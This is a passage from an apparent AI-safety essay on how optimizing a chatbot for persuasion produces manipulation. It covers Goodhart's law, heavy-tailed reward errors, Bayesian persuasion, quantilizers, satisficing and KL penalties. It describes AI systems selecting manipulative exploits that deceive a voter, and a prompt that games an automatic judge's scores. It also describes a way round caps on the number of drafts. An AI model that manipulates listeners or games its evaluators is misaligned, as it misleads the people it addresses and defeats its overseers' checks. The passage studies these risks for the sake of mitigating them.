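chance of sending an exploit = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹·e(u) du

A larger n moves the weight in this average toward u = 1. If e(u) rises over the whole range of u, every increase in n raises the risk. If e(u) rises and then falls, as it does when rare decisive reasons outscore the exploits, the risk eventually falls too. The share of exploits in the base distribution sets the risk at n = 1 but gives little information about how the risk changes as n grows.

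An operator can estimate e(u) without reading every draft. A system could write and score a million drafts, and people could read only the best hundred, which would show roughly what a best-of-10,000 system tends to send. Tests with twelve drafts can't show this, because the winner of twelve is on average only in the top 8% or so of the base distribution, and e(u) could be quite different in the top 0.01%.

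### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen. All four can affect a voter who judges how sound an argument is by how convincing it feels.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so selecting for the proxy also selects for noise. The most convincing of twelve drafts is probably convincing partly because it is sound and partly because of a lucky phrase. It is less sound than it seems, but still likely to be sounder than an average draft. Every imperfect measure has this effect. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) consider it the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to overcome, because ordinary Bayesian reasoning can correct for it.

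In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was designed for. Similarly, a voter's judgement may work well on the arguments she usually hears, but nobody has tested it on the best of ten million. According to Demski and Garrabrant, typical outputs avoid this problem, but optimizing too hard produces atypical ones. They say extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because behavior changes sharply. Extremal Goodhart is the best support for the idea that weak and strong optimization differ in kind.

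Causal Goodhart comes from acting on the proxy directly, as when a teacher raises test scores by changing the grades. People who have good evidence often cite statistics, so statistics are a sign of good evidence, but adding statistics to every reply doesn't give a model good evidence. Best-of-n can only select statistics that the base model wrote. A model trained by RL can learn to add them, so it has more opportunity to break the connection between statistics and good evidence.

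Adversarial Goodhart needs another agent with different goals. Here that agent is the persuader, who knows the voter will accept whichever arguments convince her and selects arguments accordingly. Manheim and Garrabrant show how even weak selection by such an agent can take over the other party's choice. In their example, the agent's measure is uncorrelated with its goal across all the options, but correlated with it among the options the other party then selects. A check on average replies could therefore miss the problem. Gao and colleagues warn that their measured over-optimization curves don't capture this kind of Goodhart, because their models weren't capable enough to use adversarial strategies.

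The case for weak optimization depends on how the model writes its drafts. Choosing from only a few drafts gives some protection if a mostly honest model writes them without tailoring them to the voter. But if the model can already predict what will persuade this voter and uses that in every draft, even the first may exploit the voter.

### How heavy the tails are

The regressional kind can ruin a search, even though it looks mild. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, treat the score as the sum of a true value V and an independent error X. For persuasion, V could be how well an argument supports its conclusion, and X whatever else makes it convincing, such as flattery or a false statistic. They study how the expected V of a message that scores at least t changes as t grows.

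If V and X are both normally distributed, extreme values are so rare that a high total most likely comes from a fairly high value of each. With a standard deviation of 1 for both, a total of 10 is about 72 billion times as likely to come from 5 and 5 as from 10 and 0. But if the probability densities fall off much more slowly, as exp(−√x), 10 and 0 is about 3.7 times as likely as 5 and 5. The top-scoring messages then get nearly all of their score from either V or X, and if one has a heavier tail, it is the main source of the score in nearly all of them.

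Thomas and Kwa prove that if X is heavy-tailed and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the winning draft's expected V ends up no higher than an unselected draft's. In their worked example, it rises at first, then falls back as the search gets stronger. If the tail of X is lighter than exponential, the winning draft's expected V grows without limit.

A commenter objected to calling an outcome "catastrophic" when it is no worse than the starting point. The objection is weaker for persuasion, because if the winning reply is far more convincing than a first draft, it moves the voter much further even though its argument is no sounder.

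The tails of the error distribution also determine how selective an operator can safely be. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the correlation ρ between the measure and the goal before any selection. For errors with thick tails, such as power-law errors, their results suggest that keeping a smaller share of candidates than about √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. Even with a correlation of 0.9, that threshold is about half the candidates, which in KL terms is roughly best-of-4. With a correlation of 0.99, it is 14%, or about best-of-18. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

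With normally distributed errors and the same correlation of 0.99, the measure instead stays informative until the operator keeps fewer than about one candidate in 50 billion. A scoring program that agrees closely with expert judgement on ordinary replies could therefore be safe at any practical search strength or unsafe beyond eighteen drafts, depending on how its errors are distributed.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* reports that a search for the high-scoring extremes of existing reward models gave results consistent with light-tailed error. This is mildly reassuring about reward models trained to judge the quality of replies, but it is much weaker evidence about human listeners, whose mistakes about what is true could still be heavy-tailed.

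These results all assume that the error is independent of the true value, and a reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's essay thought this implausible for the cases people worry about most. If a text contains superhumanly clever manipulation, the reader's error will be large because a person or a search process made it large, so it won't behave like random noise.

Dropping the assumption can make the results worse. Thomas and Kwa give an example in which the scoring is accurate for very good and very bad options but has large, normally distributed errors for middling ones. The top scores then go almost entirely to middling options, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero. Making the scores of excellent options more accurate ruins the search, because those options no longer benefit from lucky overestimates. This would happen in persuasion if listeners judged excellent arguments correctly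 but could be badly wrong about mediocre ones.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that dependence between true value and error does little damage when the two are jointly normal and the value varies more than the error. The true value still grows as the search gets harder. But in another case, large heavy-tailed errors tend to accompany low true values, and harder selection drives the value toward its minimum. It falls faster when the tail of the error is lighter. Predicting what a search will find therefore requires knowing whether the most misleading messages tend to be the worst ones, as well as how heavy the tail is.

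### Being convinced as evidence

Stronger search can mislead the voter even when no draft is an exploit. Suppose the chatbot's operator wants her to believe a claim whether or not it is true, and every draft contains only accurate statements. Each draft has a 5% chance of containing an argument she finds convincing if the claim is true, but only a 1% chance if it is false, because good-looking evidence is harder to find for false claims.

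With a single draft, finding the reply convincing is good evidence, since it is five times as likely if the claim is true. With n drafts, the system sends her a convincing reply whenever at least one draft is convincing. The weight of the evidence is then:

(1 − 0.95ⁿ) / (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

| Drafts n | Chance of convincing her if true | Chance if false | Weight of evidence | Her belief, starting from 50% |
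|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 5.0 | 83% |
| 10 | 40% | 9.6% | 4.2 | 81% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 1.0 | 50% |

The last column shows the belief she should reach if she knows how many drafts there were. With 1,000 drafts, she learns nothing from a convincing reply, but if she thinks she is reading a first draft, her belief will still end up at 83%.

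With twelve drafts, the weight is still about 4.0, so little is lost by this measure. The loss is gradual and doesn't depend on what scores highest, so it occurs even when honest reasons score higher than every exploit.

The voter can also learn from a failed search. If the system tries 100 drafts, it is about 62 times as likely to find none that convinces her when the claim is false as when it is true. A listener who knew how hard an opponent had searched could therefore take a weak case as strong evidence against the claim.

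### A fully rational listener

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask how far a speaker can influence someone who makes no reasoning mistakes. In their leading example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible. Both start out thinking there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if the judge's estimate reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and whom to subpoena, but must by law report the full outcome.

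The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of the time if an investigation reveals the whole truth. The prosecutor gets the most convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. It points to guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, which just meets the judge's threshold, so she convicts them all. She is right to do so by her own standard, even though she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

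The investigation benefits only the prosecutor. If the judge always acquitted, she would decide correctly in 70% of cases. With the investigation, she correctly convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty and correctly acquits another 40%, so she is still right in 70% of cases.

The example also shows the limits of persuading such a listener. Averaged over the possible results of an investigation, her belief after hearing the evidence must equal her belief beforehand, so any investigation that sometimes makes her more confident of guilt must sometimes make her less confident. The prosecutor benefits only because she convicts once her confidence reaches a threshold. A speaker rewarded for the average change in her belief would gain nothing, however hard he optimized. Wei and colleagues borrow the sender and receiver from this tradition for their experiments on training persuaders, but they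 reward the sender for changing the receiver's belief, which it can learn to do on average only because the receivers aren't ideal Bayesians.

If the voter were this rational and knew n, a chatbot that searched through too many drafts would fail to persuade her. Suppose she starts at 30%, supports the policy only if she reaches 50%, and faces the chatbot whose drafts convince with chances of 5% and 1%. To move her from 30% to 50%, a reply needs an evidential weight of at least 7/3. A convincing reply has that weight if the chatbot searches through no more than 50 drafts, and with 50 it wins her support about 55% of the time. At 51 drafts the weight falls just below 7/3, so even a convincing reply would not win her support. An operator who had to disclose n would therefore stop at 50 drafts even if no rule limited the search.

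Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the listener knows how the speaker chose the investigation and that the speaker can't distort or conceal the result. Real chatbots don't satisfy these assumptions. Best-of-n, for example, hides n − 1 drafts from the listener. If the law required disclosing the number of drafts, the voter's situation would be closer to the judge's, but she would also need to know how often false claims produce convincing drafts, and very few people could do the calculation during a chat. The model is most useful as a baseline. It shows that a speaker can benefit from selecting evidence even when the listener has no weaknesses to exploit, and that optimizing harder keeps helping the speaker without limit only when the listener doesn't know about it or fails to allow for it.

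### Why easy exploits might be rare

Real listeners aren't perfect Bayesians, but they can resist some manipulation. Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, argues on evolutionary grounds that easy ways to manipulate people should be rare. Our ancestors probably did better if they could manipulate others and avoid being manipulated. If a few well-chosen sentences from a stranger could reliably change people's behavior in important ways, others would have exploited this long ago, and resistance would have spread.

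Barnes finds some support for this in the record of political persuasion. Canvassing in the United States seems to have very small effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. The CIA's MKUltra program looked for extreme methods of controlling people and had little success, though she notes that it may not have been careful research.

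In terms of the models, the argument is a reason to think that exploits are rare among ordinary messages and that the ones people do meet don't score much higher than good arguments. It is weaker evidence about the very highest scores, because evolution could protect people only against tricks they met often enough to matter, from human speakers who could try out a few lines at a time. An exploit that turns up once in a billion drafts would hardly ever have occurred in conversation, so there would have been no selection pressure to resist it, but a strong search looks for such messages.

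Barnes limits the argument to short interactions with people we don't trust, and many AI systems fall outside that limit. People have to trust someone, and she thinks friends and partners probably influence our views much more than strangers do. The time it takes a person to build a relationship now limits this kind of influence, but an AI companion or assistant could spend months with each of its millions of users. Its influence could last without any single conversation permanently changing a user's mind, as long as the user trusted it above other sources and came back before the effect wore off.

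Human feedback is also cheap. Barnes calculates that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour, with people reporting their opinions afterward, which is more practice than any human persuader has had. She adds that fake video or photographs could sway people even if they know the evidence might be fake, and that people evolved without any experience of such things.

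The training signal has a weakness, though, because what people say right after a conversation may not match what they believe a week later or how they act. A system trained on immediate answers might become very good at getting people to say they agree. Lasting influence is therefore harder to optimize for, but Barnes expects it to become easier to measure as people talk to the same systems regularly.

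### Searching for a high rating

Most of these models treat optimization strength as a setting that someone has to get right. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, thinks the mistake comes earlier, in building a system that aims to find whatever an evaluator rates highest. If some plans would fool the evaluator into rating them highly, the AI is searching for those plans too. A better evaluator changes which plans succeed but doesn't change the AI's aim.

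Turner illustrates this with two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard, and the other about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard. They behave the same way at first. As the second child gets cleverer, he notices and starts to exploit quirks in her ratings, which go up, for example, when he spends time near a gym teacher she is attracted to. The first child could discover the same quirks but would have no use for them. He might still occasionally fool himself without trying to.

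Similarly, one chatbot might aim to help the voter understand the policy, while another aims for a high predicted change in her opinion. The first might well check whether an explanation is likely to convince her, much as the doctor in the earlier example chose between two accurate letters. Turner objects to making the rating the goal of the whole search, but not to considering a few options and taking the one that seems best. His objection resembles Klenk's complaint about indifference to reasons, but Turner's concern is that the system will eventually do something terrible.

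Turner's argument applies less clearly to best-of-12 with an ordinary language model. The model that writes the drafts may not be trying to score well, and the program that ranks them doesn't plan. Such a system can select an exploit only if one turns up by chance. RL training on the same score is more worrying because it could produce a model that tries to score well from its first draft. Capping the number of drafts would then accomplish little, because the model would be doing the search internally.

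Turner's critics can reasonably object that nobody has a reliable way to give a model the first child's values, whereas a score is easy to write down and train on. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* contrasts objectives that score outcomes with objectives that score the agent's actions directly, as in training a model to imitate people. A chatbot trained to imitate honest explainers has no incentive to look for exploits, or to find a better explanation than any its teachers wrote. A system trained on outcomes might discover things people don't know how to do, including the decisive honest reason that turns up once in 10,000 drafts, which the imitating chatbot would rarely find.

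## Quantilization, satisficing and other limits on optimization

An operator might want the voter's chatbot to write messages more persuasive than its first drafts but fear what a search through a million drafts would find. The natural compromise is mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal to a limited degree, without searching for the extreme solution. AI safety researchers have tried to define mild optimization precisely, mostly for agents far more capable than a chatbot. The simplest attempt is satisficing, which accepts any option that meets a set threshold.

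### Why a threshold isn't enough

Suppose the operator lets the system send any reply that is expected to move the voter at least five points on a 100-point scale. This rule allows extreme replies, though it doesn't require them. A fabricated statistic that moves her forty points meets the threshold, and so does a fair argument that moves her six.

Capping the score doesn't help much. Suppose a reply scores 1 if the voter ends up supporting the policy and 0 if she doesn't. The system can never be certain of her support, so it will choose a reply with a 99.9% chance of persuading her over one with a 99% chance, and it will keep searching for replies that raise the chance further.

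A capable agent could also satisfice by building a maximizer. MIRI calls this an obvious objection to satisficing, since maximizing can be a very effective way to reach a threshold. For example, a campaign system told to gain five points per voter might train a second model as hard as possible on voters' reactions and use that model to talk to them.

With an ordinary language model, how strongly a fixed threshold optimizes depends on how rarely drafts clear it. If the system draws drafts one at a time and sends the first that clears five points, the voter receives a random draw from the part of the base distribution above the threshold. This amounts to choosing at random from the top 10% if one draft in ten clears it, and from the top 0.0001% if one in a million does. The same five-point threshold could therefore mean mild optimization for an undecided voter and extreme optimization for a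 committed one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that its model of selection above a threshold could describe a satisficing agent, so its warning about heavy-tailed errors covers satisficers too.

### How a quantilizer works

Taylor's quantilizer fixes the degree of selection and lets the score fall where it may. It works in four steps:

1. The designer chooses a base distribution D that people already trust, such as the replies a careful human adviser would write.
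2. The system ranks the possible replies by score.
3. It keeps the top fraction q, measured by how often the base distribution produces them.
4. It draws one reply at random from that fraction, in proportion to the base probabilities.

Suppose the model has only four possible replies to the voter, ranked here from the most persuasive to the least.

| Reply | Base | q = 0.25 | q = 0.1 | Maximizer |
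|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scare story | 1% | 4% | 10% | 100% |
| Explanation of the clause she dislikes | 9% | 36% | 90% | 0% |
| Story of a family who would benefit | 30% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| List of the policy's provisions | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At q = 0.25 the top two replies become four times as likely. Only half of the family story's base probability fits inside the top quarter, so it only doubles. No reply can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was, which gives the central property of quantilizers:

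Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Here Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer sends reply a. A limit on expected cost follows in one line. Let c(a) be any harm that the score leaves out, with c(a) never negative. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all replies:

expected cost under Q ≤ (expected cost under D)/q

On average, a 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most ten times as much harm that the score doesn't measure as the base distribution does, and a 0.01-quantilizer does at most a hundred times as much. These limits hold even if nobody knows which replies are harmful.

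Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm gets a higher expected score. The quantilizer makes the top-scoring replies as likely as that limit allows. Any system that made one reply fifty times as likely would risk fifty times the baseline expected harm, because all the harm might come from that reply.

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that replacing the random draw with other mixtures of optimizing and imitating can do arbitrarily badly. One such mixture deducts points for unusual replies and then sends the single best one, which an operator might prefer because a random draw can look wasteful. These mixtures settle on one action, and when the base distribution spreads its probability over a huge number of actions, that one becomes enormously more likely than before. The outcome then depends on whether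 that action is harmful.

Quantilizers are also somewhat protected against the risk that they will build a maximizer. If a careful adviser would almost never hand a voter over to an untested persuasion model, the base distribution gives that action very little probability, and the quantilizer can multiply that probability by at most 1/q.

### The bound applied to persuasion

As before, ε is the share of manipulative messages in the base distribution. Even in the worst case, where every manipulative message scores higher than all the others, the quantilizer sends a manipulative message with probability at most ε/q.

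| Fraction kept, q | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 10% | no guarantee |
| 0.001 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

If one message in a thousand is manipulative, the operator can choose from the top tenth and keep the risk to at most 1%. Choosing from the top thousandth gives no guarantee, because every message in that group could be manipulative. The second column could describe a base distribution of advertisements, if one in twenty is manipulative. Even choosing from the top half would then allow a risk of up to 10%, and an operator who wanted to keep the risk to 5% would have to choose from the whole distribution.

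The same bound applies to best-of-n with q = 1/n, since best-of-n makes no message more than n times as likely. A 0.1-quantilizer sends a reply from the 95th percentile of scores on average, while best-of-10 averages about the 91st. But if the exploits are the highest-scoring messages, best-of-n is a little safer. With ε = 0.001, best-of-1,000 sends an exploit 63% of the time, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.001 always does.

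An operator can build a quantilizer from the same components as best-of-n, for example by drawing 1,000 drafts and picking at random from the best 100. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) found that best-of-n over-optimizes when n is large and proposed a more complicated correction. Sriraman and Block (2026) responded with the quantilizer design in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They measure a reward model's error by how often it disagrees with the true ranking of two typical replies. In their guarantee for best-of-n, the allowance for such errors grows with the number of drafts. If the system instead picks at random from the top 1/M of the drafts, the allowance grows with M rather than with the number of drafts.

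But this protects the voter only if the "true ranking" orders replies by the quality of their reasons, not by how much each would actually sway her.

The bound restrains good messages as much as bad ones. In the earlier example, one draft in 10,000 contained a decisive honest reason and one in 100 was an exploit. A 0.1-quantilizer sends a decisive reason at most once in 1,000 replies. If the decisive reasons rank highest and the exploits come next, it sends an exploit 10% of the time. That rate rises to 99% at q = 0.01, then falls to 90% at q = 0.001 and zero at q = 0.0001. As with best-of-n, a moderate amount of optimization can be worse than either a little or a lot.

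### Where the guarantee runs out

The limit on risk depends on ε, the share of unselected replies that are manipulative, and estimating ε requires reading many replies. If reviewers read 3,000 unselected replies and find nothing manipulative, they can be about 95% confident that ε is below 0.001. To guarantee a risk of at most 1% when sampling from the top 1% of replies (q = 0.01), they would need ε below 0.0001. Establishing that with the same confidence would take about 30,000 replies with none found manipulative. Reviewers would also have to agree on what counts as manipulative.

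The base distribution may also be untrustworthy because, in a real system, it is usually a model that predicts what trustworthy people would write, and its predictions can be wrong. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show theoretically that constraining an agent to stay close to such a model in KL divergence stops being reliable when the agent is advanced enough. A predictor with limited data can't rule out that a careful adviser would do something odd in an unfamiliar situation, so the agent can find odd behaviour to which the predictor doesn't assign a very low probability. They think present systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, although an experiment with a fine-tuned language model suggests that the result could matter in practice. Their argument is about KL constraints, but the same doubt about D applies to a quantilizer whose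 base is a predictive model.

Small risks also add up. At a 1% risk per message, a chatbot that sends 1,000 messages sends about ten manipulative ones. A company that sends ten million messages a day could send 100,000 manipulative ones, compared with 10,000 from the unselected model.

Conversations are harder still, because some exploits take several turns. A system might win the voter's confidence, get her to agree to a few harmless statements, and then use them against her. If it applies a 0.1-quantilizer to each of seven replies, the factors multiply, and a given conversation can become up to ten million times as likely. Even best-of-2 at every turn allows a factor of 128. To keep the factor for the whole conversation at ten, the operator would have to choose each reply from the top 72%, which would leave little selection. MIRI reports that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave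 poorly in repeated games.

The operator could instead quantilize over complete strategies for a conversation, each with a planned answer to everything the voter might say. But the number of strategies grows exponentially with the number of situations they must cover. SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that don't maximize, considers this kind of quantilization intractable in complex environments.

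The ε/q bound also treats all manipulative replies alike, whether they exaggerate a risk or talk someone out of their savings. The bound on expected harm accounts for severity, but to use it the operator must know the average harm under the base distribution, and very rare disasters can dominate that average. Suppose one base reply in a million would ruin the person who reads it. Reviewers who read 30,000 base replies would probably not see one. Quantilizing at q = 0.01 could raise the rate to one in 10,000, enough to ruin a thousand people if ten million each read one reply.

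These limits don't answer the moral objection that the system is indifferent to reasons, because a quantilizer scored on belief change still picks its replies without regard to whether they give the voter reasons.

### Carey's conditions for the guarantee

The bound on cost assumes that whatever the score leaves out can only be bad. Carey asked what happens without that assumption. He splits an action's true performance into an explicit reward U, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward I, which covers everything else. For the chatbot, U would be the predicted change in the voter's belief, and I would include whether the reply leaves her better informed or needlessly frightened. He assumes that the demonstrations, which play the part of the base distribution, have an average implicit reward of at least −k. If the implicit reward of an action can never exceed c, then

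expected true performance ≥ expected U − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

With c = 0 this is Taylor's result. The last term shows how hidden benefits weaken it. Suppose nine in ten base replies do the voter one unit of unscored good and the tenth does nine units of harm. The average is zero, so the base looks harmless and k = 0. But if the harmful replies are the most persuasive, a 0.1-quantilizer sends only those, and the voter suffers nine units of harm every time. An operator should therefore measure the harm in the base distribution without letting good replies offset it. The ε/q calculation does this, because it counts a beneficial reply as zero harm.

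Carey proves which strategy has the best guarantee in each case:

| What the score leaves out | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Unlimited harm, limited benefit | Quantilizer |
| Limited harm, unlimited benefit | Maximizing U, or plain imitation |
| Unlimited harm and unlimited benefit | Plain imitation only |

In the last case, any departure from the demonstrations can be arbitrarily bad, because the strategy might take a terrible action slightly more often and a wonderful one slightly less often. Political persuasion could belong in this case if a few votes might decide something very important. A single conversation about a consumer product seems closer to the first row.

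He then tested quantilizers on three simple computer games, each with a proxy that rewards the wrong thing:

- In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach the finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. An agent trained to maximize the proxy stayed on the right-hand hill.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot should keep moving forward, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. The maximizing agent leaned over and fell.
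- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the ordinary score, but the designer dislikes a trick that traps the ball between two bumpers. The maximizing agent used the trick.

Carey collected recordings of people playing each game, from 380 games of pinball to 3,835 of Hopper. He ranked the recordings by the proxy and trained neural networks to imitate the top fraction. Hackenburg and colleagues' fine-tuning on their most persuasive dialogues is similar to this method.

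The quantilizers beat the maximizing agents in all three games but did less well against plain imitation of all the recordings. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was much better than imitation, but larger values of q brought no substantial improvement. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is too generous, given the results in those last two games.

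The results don't match the theory either. Only Video Pinball meets the conditions for the guarantee, since the bumper trick can only lose points, yet quantilization did best in Hopper. Part of the reason may be that a network trained on the top recordings only approximates a quantilizer. It can generalize from them in ways that exceed the 1/q limit, and so could a language model fine-tuned on persuasive dialogues. The test was also small, with three games and five training runs per method, and none of the games involves a listener.

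### Choosing the fraction

Armstrong, who proposed the siren worlds, has described several ways a quantilizer can fail even with a trusted base. Each reply has a score and some amount of hidden harm. Quantilization works when many replies score fairly well and do little harm, and the harmful ones are mainly those with the very highest scores. If q is too large, the system keeps so many mediocre replies that it achieves little, and if q is too small, it keeps only the harmful ones. If every reply that scores well is also very harmful, no value of q is useful.

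That last case could arise in persuasion when the operator wants the voter to believe something false, because honest replies may hardly move her and everything near the top of the ranking could be an exploit. The right q therefore depends on the target belief as well as the model, and an operator who uses the same q for every campaign will get it wrong for some.

Armstrong also considered drawing from all actions that score within a certain percentage of the maximum. This version is less likely to keep mediocre actions but more likely to keep only harmful ones. For the chatbot, one extremely effective lie could score so high that no honest reply would be within that range.

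He also suggested, more practically, making sure that a safe way of scoring well exists. In his example, the designers of an AI that has to make a paperclip leave suitable tools lying around. Designers might similarly give a persuasion system a file of accurate evidence about the policy, so that the base distribution contains more arguments that are both strong and honest. This wouldn't lower the worst-case bound unless it also lowered ε, but it would make the worst case less likely.

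### Stopping early

In practice engineers seldom use quantilizers. They more often optimize until quality starts to fall and then stop. The classic evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who in 2022 used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, optimized replies against the smaller models, and watched what happened to the large model's score, which stood for true quality. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true quality followed two simple curves:

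best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on factors such as the size of the smaller reward model and the amount of data used to train it. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. If quality peaked at 12 drafts, for instance, the gain would disappear by roughly 1,400. For RL, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve on up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

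These experiments show that the peak in answer quality can be regular enough to predict. More data and larger reward models raised the peak, while reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Because the experiments measured the general quality of answers, they don't show where to stop optimizing a persuader.

Later work has questioned whether there must be a peak. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) give a theorem on how expected true quality changes as best-of-n uses more drafts. According to the theorem, it keeps rising, keeps falling, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

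The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose a reply is sound if its score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and unsound otherwise. The chance that the highest-scoring draft is sound is 40% with one draft, 60% with three, 1% with fifty and 63% with 10,000. It rises, falls and rises again, whereas the theorem allows only one change of direction. The theorem does hold if quality changes direction at most once as the score increases. Whether persuasive messages meet this condition is unknown, so an operator who saw quality fall after three drafts couldn't be sure it would keep falling with more.

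Khalaf and colleagues also provide a procedure, HedgeTune, for finding the best number of drafts. It requires a sample of replies whose scores and true quality are both known. In one test, they made the score misleading only for the top 5% of 60,000 replies. With about fifty or more drafts, a softer version of best-of-n, which sometimes sends a lower-scoring draft, achieved about 10% higher true quality than the ordinary version. When higher scores always meant lower true quality, the best choice was not to select by score at all.

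For the voter's chatbot, somebody would have to judge whether a sample of replies gives sound reasons. Even then, the peak would be where the average reply is best, and some of the winning replies there may already be exploits, because better explanations in the others can outweigh a few exploits in the average. An operator who cares about exploits has to count them separately and will probably stop optimizing before the peak.

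Stopping early also requires a reliable measure of how far optimization has gone. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that distance from the base model can't by itself rank systems by risk, because a system can move far while the score remains accurate, or move slightly and find a nearby way to exploit the score. In one reported case, a revised prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) used vocabulary that an automatic judge scored highly. The judge's pass rate for the model's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no more precise at its actual task of identifying defects.

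A campaign could get around any cap on drafts by selecting among prompts instead. It could test fifty sets of instructions on voters, keep the most persuasive and then send only first drafts. Every reply would have n = 1, even though the campaign had selected for persuasive effect before the conversation began. The ε/q calculation should therefore use the base distribution from before that selection.

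### KL penalties

Developers who train a model with RL often penalize it for moving away from the base model. The model then maximizes the expected score minus β times the KL divergence from the base, where a larger β (unrelated to the β in the curves above) keeps it closer. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. True quality depended on how far the model had moved, and the penalty didn't improve it at a given distance. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

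A KL penalty can also allow the rare, extreme messages that the theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* relies on, which concerns heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the chance that a base message's error exceeds t is about 1/t³, so an error above 10,000 occurs once in a trillion messages, and training raises that to one in a thousand. The average score rises by at least 10, while the KL is only about 0.02 nats, roughly a tenth of the figure for best-of-2. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same change would require a KL of about 50,000 nats, and the penalty would rule it out. A 0.1-quantilizer could raise a one-in-a-trillion chance to at most one in a hundred billion, whatever the shape of the tail.

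The theorem shows that such a policy exists but doesn't show that training will find it. The highest-scoring string the researchers found for a real reward model was hardly worth exploiting, since using it 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. However, they didn't search all possible strings. They also suspect that the errors of real reward models depend on true quality, which would explain, even if the tails are light, why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall.

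Bounded rewards prevent this failure, and some measures of persuasion are bounded. A voter's opinion can't move more than 100 points on a 100-point scale. But donations, purchases and hours spent in an app have no natural limit of this kind, and a few people may account for much of the total. A company could cap the reward per person, but then the score would no longer match what the company wants.

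### Aiming for a target

SatisfIA replaces maximization with aspirations. In the simplest case, an agent's aspiration is a number that its expected result should equal. A satisficer that needs at least five points may still aim for fifty, but an agent with an aspiration of exactly five fails if it averages fifty.

An agent can meet its target on average and still take extreme actions. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent that has to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature and does so on average, by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Similarly, a chatbot could move voters five points on average by sending one in ten of them a lie that moves them fifty points and sending the rest nothing.

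The project's algorithm avoids this by mixing less extreme actions. For each action, the agent calculates the highest and lowest expected totals it could still reach afterward. It picks one action that would fall at or below the target and another that would reach or exceed it, then randomizes between them so that the average equals the target. After each step, it adjusts the target for the next one. SatisfIA proves that this meets the original target exactly if the agent predicts the world correctly and that target was attainable.

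Aiming for a target leaves the designer more choice than maximizing does, because many strategies usually meet a target while very few reach a maximum. The designer can then prefer strategies that vary less or change less in the world. A persuader, for example, might prefer ordinary replies that each move the voter a little. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends the approach to several measures without adding them into a single score, and criticizes quantilizers for relying on just one. An operator could then set one target for belief change and another for how well voters do on a factual quiz afterward.

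The approach is hard to apply to today's chatbots. Under SatisfIA, designers would write the decision procedure by hand and keep it separate from the agent's model of the world, which rules out a single language model trained to do everything. The agent also needs accurate predictions of how people will respond. Finally, somebody has to choose a target, such as raising a voter's support for a policy by five points, but the right amount depends on how good the case for the policy is.

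All these methods limit how far a system's behavior shifts or how high a score it pursues, without checking what its messages contain. A developer can also penalize bad tactics directly. Wei and colleagues, for example, define aligned persuasion as the largest belief change that keeps a separate score for acceptable tactics above a set minimum.

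## Experiments that train models to persuade other models

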